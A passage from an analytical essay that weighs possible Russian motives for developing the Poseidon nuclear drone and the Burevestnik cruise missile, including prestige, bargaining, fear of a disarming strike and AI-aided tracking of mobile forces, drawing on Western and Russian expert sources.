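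The second answer looks weak. In September 2022 Russia had room under the treaty for more missiles, with 540 deployed missiles and bombers against a limit of 700, but almost no room for more warheads, with 1,549 against a limit of 1,550. Two submarines with six Poseidons each and nine Burevestnik launchers with one missile each would add only 21 warheads to an arsenal of about 1,800, an increase of just over 1 per cent. If the weapons are worth having as a hedge, it is because they travel differently, and a small number might be enough for that.

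### Prestige, the election and bargaining

Nearly every analyst gives some weight to status. Kofman describes Moscow as "status driven" and still looking for the recognition the Soviet Union enjoyed in the 1970s. Notte and colleagues take the novelty of all five weapons as a sign that Russia wanted to outdo other countries. Kroenig and colleagues add that Russia may struggle to keep up with the United States and China in fields such as artificial intelligence, and so may have put more effort into nuclear weapons, where it has expertise.

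The desire for status does not easily explain why Russia kept both programmes secret for years, because a secret weapon brings no prestige. According to Cooper, officials were still arguing about how much to reveal until shortly before the address. Status explains the publicity, and perhaps the refusal to give up after so many failures, better than it explains the decision to start.

The election explains the timing of the presentation. Putin moved the address to a hall where giant screens could display the weapons, and Cooper thinks electoral considerations were "to the fore". *Russia's new nuclear weapons are about missile defense* (romeosquared.eu, 2018) summarises Baev's argument, which gives two other domestic reasons, justifying the new armament programme and distracting people from poor results in Syria. A US nuclear policy review had also described the underwater drone a month earlier,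 though not the cruise missile, so there was less point in keeping the drone secret.

It is harder to judge whether Russia wanted the weapons for bargaining. *Military Application of Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), links the political value of both weapons to the uncertain future of New START. Kroenig and colleagues suggest that Russia could have offered to give them up to avoid cuts to its large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons. In December 2019 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia was ready to bring two other new weapons, Sarmat and Avangard, under the treaty. Russia may once have meant to trade Poseidon and Burevestnik, but it never did, and both were still in development when New START expired.

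### Uses in war and pressure over Ukraine

Some analysts have looked for uses short of all-out nuclear retaliation. Warren (2025), in *Russian Novel Nuclear Weapons and War-Fighting Capabilities*, thinks Poseidon could attack aircraft carrier groups, which Russian strategists doubt their existing weapons could stop. Cooper says Russian journalists have also reported a conventionally armed version of the drone, called Tsefalopod. But Warren argues that, because carriers move, the submarine *Belgorod* might have to come within reach of American anti-submarine forces to hit one. He considers retaliation the more likely use.

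Warren calls Burevestnik a poor weapon for fighting a war. He thinks it would scatter radioactive material along its whole route, starting over Russia, and that a government would accept this only after a nuclear attack had devastated the country. This objection depends on the engine being as dirty as he assumes, which outsiders have not been able to establish. But even a clean Burevestnik would be slow, and Russia has plenty of faster missiles for a limited strike.

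Kroenig and colleagues also imagine Russia using the weapons to frighten an opponent in a crisis, by having Burevestnik circle near Europe for hours or a Poseidon wait outside a harbour. They doubt that the Kremlin would take the risk, because it prefers tight control over nuclear weapons and could lose one or have it shot down. Warren lists the main drivers as deterrence, status and the interests of domestic groups, and does not claim that any of these uses was the original purpose.

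George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, sees the recent publicity as an attempt to frighten Western governments into doing less for Ukraine. He told the Kyiv Independent that it was "a cognitive warfare effort". This is a plausible reason for announcing two tests within days of each other in October 2025. It also makes sense of Medvedev's remark about Poseidon and Britain, one of Ukraine's main supporters. But both programmes are too old for it to explain why Russia began them.

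## Did Russia fear that its forces could be found and destroyed, with or without AI?

Russian officials and military experts fear that an enemy could destroy the country's nuclear forces before Russia could use them. There is much less evidence that this fear led Russia to build Poseidon or Burevestnik. The Russian experts who write about AI and nuclear weapons do not present either system as an answer to AI-aided tracking.

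In 2018 Putin described the danger of missile defence, which threatens missiles after launch. A disarming strike would destroy them before launch, in their silos, on their trucks or aboard their submarines. The two fears are related, but a weapon's ability to evade interceptors addresses only the first. To survive a disarming strike, Russia needs launchers that an attacker cannot find or cannot hit in time.

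### The fear of a disarming strike

Kofman writes that Russia is concerned about the survivability of its arsenal and describes a "pervasive fear" that some combination of conventional and nuclear attack could neutralise it. He expects Moscow to keep a hedge against American breakthroughs in missile defence or counterforce weapons. But he describes the new weapons themselves as a hedge against breakthroughs in missile defence, without mentioning counterforce.

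Richard Connolly, an associate fellow at RUSI, connects the fear more closely to the weapons in a chapter of *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021). He thinks Russia modernised its strategic arsenal because it feared that Soviet-era weapons might not get through future missile defences and that American long-range conventional weapons might destroy its forces first. He cites Prompt Global Strike, a US programme for hitting targets anywhere in the world at very short notice, as an example of the second threat. Connolly is explaining the whole modernisation, including ordinary missiles, and he quotes Putin on missile defences but no Russian source on the fear of a conventional strike.

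Other evidence supports him on the second fear. Podvig also reports Russian complaints that the United States could use such weapons against Russia's strategic forces. Baklitskiy (2020) examined the wider problem for the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, in *High-precision long-range conventional systems and their impact on strategic stability*.

Russian arguments about space combine the fear of missile defence with the fear of a first strike. Podvig, who wrote the space chapter in the study by Bendett and colleagues, notes that Russian officials often say a space-based missile defence could attack Russia's strategic forces pre-emptively. In 2021 he thought the worry was probably unwarranted, because nobody was developing weapons of this kind. Golden Dome has since made space-based interceptors an American goal, but an interceptor designed to hit a rising missile would not necessarily survive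 the fall through the atmosphere to hit a mobile launcher on the ground.

Russia's published nuclear policy covers both fears. Putin signed the *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* in June 2020 and replaced it with a new version in November 2024. Each lists the military dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter. The 2020 list includes missile defences, precision conventional weapons, hypersonic weapons, attack drones, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and strike systems in space. The 2024 list keeps all of these and adds others, including anti-satellite weapons. Both versions also say that Russia could use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked state or military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, which is a clear official sign that Russia fears such an attack.

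Neither list names artificial intelligence, reconnaissance satellites or the tracking of mobile missiles and submarines. The lists may imply a concern that an enemy could find Russia's forces, since a precise weapon is little use against a target nobody can find. Both appeared years after work on Poseidon and Burevestnik began, so they are better evidence of what worried Russia in 2020 and 2024 than of why it began developing the weapons.

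Ukraine has since shown that some of Russia's strategic forces can be found and hit. PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter from autumn 2025, lists many Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian heavy bombers, air bases and early-warning radars. Kofman counts nine bombers lost in 2025. But bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of the force to find. The PIR Center chapter concludes that conventional weapons can disrupt strategic forces, but would take a great deal of time and ammunition to destroy them completely.

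### Would the new weapons survive a first strike?

Podvig argues in *Russia's Current Nuclear Modernization and Arms Control* that Poseidon and Burevestnik are vulnerable to a counterforce strike. He sees no reason why they would survive better than Russia's existing missiles and submarines. Russia will have only a few of them, so they lack the "safety in numbers" of a force with hundreds of launchers. He thinks this would make a miscalculation more likely in a crisis.

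His point counts against the fear of being found as the main motive, because a reactor's advantages begin only after launch. A government worried chiefly about losing its launchers would probably spend the money on launchers that are harder to find. Russia had such a project in Barguzin, a ballistic missile carried on a train that could have hidden on the ordinary rail network, but dropped it while it kept paying for Poseidon and Burevestnik. This is only suggestive, because Russia already had truck-mounted missiles and may have thought them good enough.

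Kofman mentions Peresvet, a satellite-dazzling laser that Russia has deployed with its missile regiments. It fits the fear of being found much better than Poseidon or Burevestnik does, because dazzling a satellite as it passes overhead could help truck-mounted missiles leave their bases unseen.

The best reply to Podvig is that variety itself protects Russia's forces. Connolly infers from the wide range of new systems that Russian officials consider variety crucial to deterrence. To disarm Russia, an attacker would have to destroy every kind of launcher at almost the same moment, and would need different sensors to find each kind, such as satellites for trucks and sonar for submarines. Kofman makes the related point that extra launchers give the United States more targets to cover, while extra warheads on existing missiles do not.

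The numbers involved are small, though. Kofman counts 13 Russian ballistic-missile submarines in service. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is then:

1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 75 per cent

Adding *Belgorod* and *Khabarovsk* makes 15 submarines and raises the chance to about 79 per cent. Two more ballistic-missile submarines would raise it as much, and each would carry 16 missiles instead of six drones.

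Even this overstates the value of the new submarines, because it assumes that each one survives or is destroyed independently. If the United States learned to track submarines reliably, it would probably find Poseidon's carriers too, since they hide in the same oceans as the rest. Burevestnik's suspected base is fixed and well known. If Russia put the missile on trucks, those trucks would be no harder to find than the ones that carry its ballistic missiles.

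Having different kinds of weapons helps only against threats that affect each kind differently. This is true of interceptors, but much less true of the sensors used to find launchers.

Russia could avoid this problem by launching both weapons early in a crisis, before an attack on their bases could destroy them. But it would then have to accept the loss of control that, according to Kroenig and colleagues, the Kremlin wants to avoid.

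### What AI would add to the search

Truck-mounted missiles survive by moving. At an assumed 40 kilometres an hour, a truck can travel 20 kilometres during a ballistic missile's half-hour flight. An attacker who saw the truck when launching the missile would have to search a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres when the warhead arrived. Roads and terrain reduce that area. More frequent satellite images reduce it further, but there are then far more images than people can examine. Software can pick out likely launchers, combine the images with radar and intercepted signals, and identify where the crews usually go.

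In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019), a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Chinese contributor Li Xiang warns that the United States could use AI to work out the deployment patterns, routes and launch sites of China's mobile missiles. China's deterrent depends on an attacker's doubt about how many missiles might survive a first strike, and this information would remove that doubt. The book's two Russian contributors discuss the threat in more general terms.

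AI-aided tracking almost certainly came too late to explain why either Russian programme began. Project Maven, a well-known Pentagon programme that uses software to analyse military imagery, started in 2017, when Burevestnik was already in testing and *Khabarovsk* had been under construction for three years. Russia may have started spending on the new weapons much earlier. According to Bendett and colleagues, comments by Sergei Ivanov, defence minister from 2001 to 2007, suggest that these weapons took about a fifth of the state's military research orders during his time in office. Ivanov was talking about the new weapons as a group, so his comments do not date either programme precisely.

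None of this rules out an older fear of satellites and sonar, which tracked Soviet forces long before anyone used machine learning to do it. AI could also have become a reason to continue with the weapons.

### Russian experts on AI and nuclear forces

Among recent Russian texts, the PIR Center's 2025 chapter comes closest to describing AI-aided counterforce. The chapter, apparently by Dmitry Stefanovich of IMEMO, a Moscow research institute, says that AI is already improving the targeting of nuclear forces before launch and can help missile defences tell warheads from decoys. But he also thinks AI can make early warning and command more reliable, and so make retaliation more certain. The chapter reprints Putin's remarks on the October 2025 Burevestnik test without linking the missile to any of this.

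The danger Stefanovich stressed most in an article written around 2019 for the Russian International Affairs Council was that officers might come to rely entirely on a machine's assessment of a crisis, and that an enemy might tamper with the data behind it. He also expected AI to help commanders move their forces out of the way of an attack. That would directly address the fear of being found, and it requires no nuclear-powered missile. He also described a model that Russian researchers had developed to predict when parts of missile systems would wear out, which they had tried on air-conditioning equipment.

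Vadim Kozyulin, one of the Russian contributors to the SIPRI book, warns that AI in missile defence, cyberattack, electronic jamming, and hypersonic and space weapons could enable military dominance "or even a disarming first strike". He also describes "strategic time pressure", in which machines analyse information so fast that commanders hand them more and more work to keep up. He does not mention Poseidon or Burevestnik when discussing these dangers.

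Saalman, the book's American editor, thinks Russia and China both fear a "false negative", in which their warning systems miss an incoming disarming strike. Better radars and satellites would make that less likely, while a slow underwater drone would only offer another way to retaliate afterwards.

Oleg Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023) is the broadest survey of this literature. He drew on Russian military journals for early warning and the command of nuclear forces, and mainly on international relations journals for strategic stability, and found that the two groups of writers only occasionally overlap. One concern he identified is that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or command sites. This is close to the fear of being found, but it concerns attacks by drones rather than a network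 that tracks trucks and submarines.

In *Arms and Diplomacy* (2020), the IMEMO scholar Alexei Arbatov discusses cyber weapons, autonomous systems and precision conventional arms, and argues that limits on many new weapons will be possible only if nuclear arms control continues.

A Russian officer who publicly connected the two weapons with AI-aided tracking would most likely do so in *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the Defence Ministry's journal. In December 2020 it published an article by A. V. Yevsyukov and A. L. Khryapin on the role of new strategic weapons in deterrence. Connolly cites the article only for possible uses of Kinzhal, such as sending a warning before a war turns nuclear.

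### Poseidon's own autonomy

When Russian experts mention AI and Poseidon together, they usually mean AI inside the drone. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a drone thousands of kilometres from its submarine has to steer itself. This does not necessarily require machine learning, since the Soviet Union already had anti-ship missiles with a good deal of automatic guidance in the 1980s.

Vasily Kashin, the other Russian contributor to the SIPRI book, writes that one of Poseidon's missions is to strengthen Russia's second-strike capability. He also says that Russia, like China, sees underwater drones as a way to make up for American superiority at sea, and that it is investing in AI research for that reason. Neither missile defence nor the fear of losing launchers explains that second purpose. Stefanovich suggests that Poseidon could also gather information or lay mines precisely, and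 warns of what might happen if such drones got out of control or ran into an adversary's.

Dara Massicot and Edward Geist, whom Bendett and colleagues quote, see Poseidon as a possible test bed for later nuclear-powered drones that could outrun the fastest crewed submarines and stay at sea for months or even years. They think that with enough progress in AI or underwater communications, Poseidon could open "an ominous new era of autonomous undersea warfare". A drone that spent months at sea would be much harder to destroy in a first strike than a submarine in harbour, so such drones might eventually give Russia the survivability that Podvig finds missing. However, Massicot and Geist are describing what Poseidon could lead to, not why Russia began it.

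Manpreet Sethi (2026), an Indian nuclear strategist, comes closest to explicitly linking Poseidon to this fear. She argues that advances in surveillance could push states to develop countermeasures, and gives Poseidon as an example. She calls it an "AI-enabled doomsday drone" that could threaten a nuclear attack despite American counterforce and anti-submarine weapons. She supports this description with a single footnote and quotes no Russian decision or statement of motive. Her claim is mostly about what Poseidon can do, and Podvig's objection applies even to that, because the submarine has to survive long enough to release the drone.

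Saalman makes a similar argument about nuclear states in general. She writes that the prospect of AI-aided reconnaissance defeating a second strike has pushed them towards faster retaliation, and that long-endurance drones offer better survivability. Poseidon fits the point about survivability better than the one about speed, since it could take days to arrive. Saalman does not say that Russia built it because of AI, and her source for its purpose is a magazine article about its underwater tests.

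The lack of a Russian source for the link is only modest evidence against it, because Russia keeps its threat assessments and weapon requirements secret. But Russian experts have written openly about disarming strikes, precision weapons and AI-aided targeting. If they thought Poseidon or Burevestnik was an answer to AI-aided targeting, at least some of them could probably have said so.
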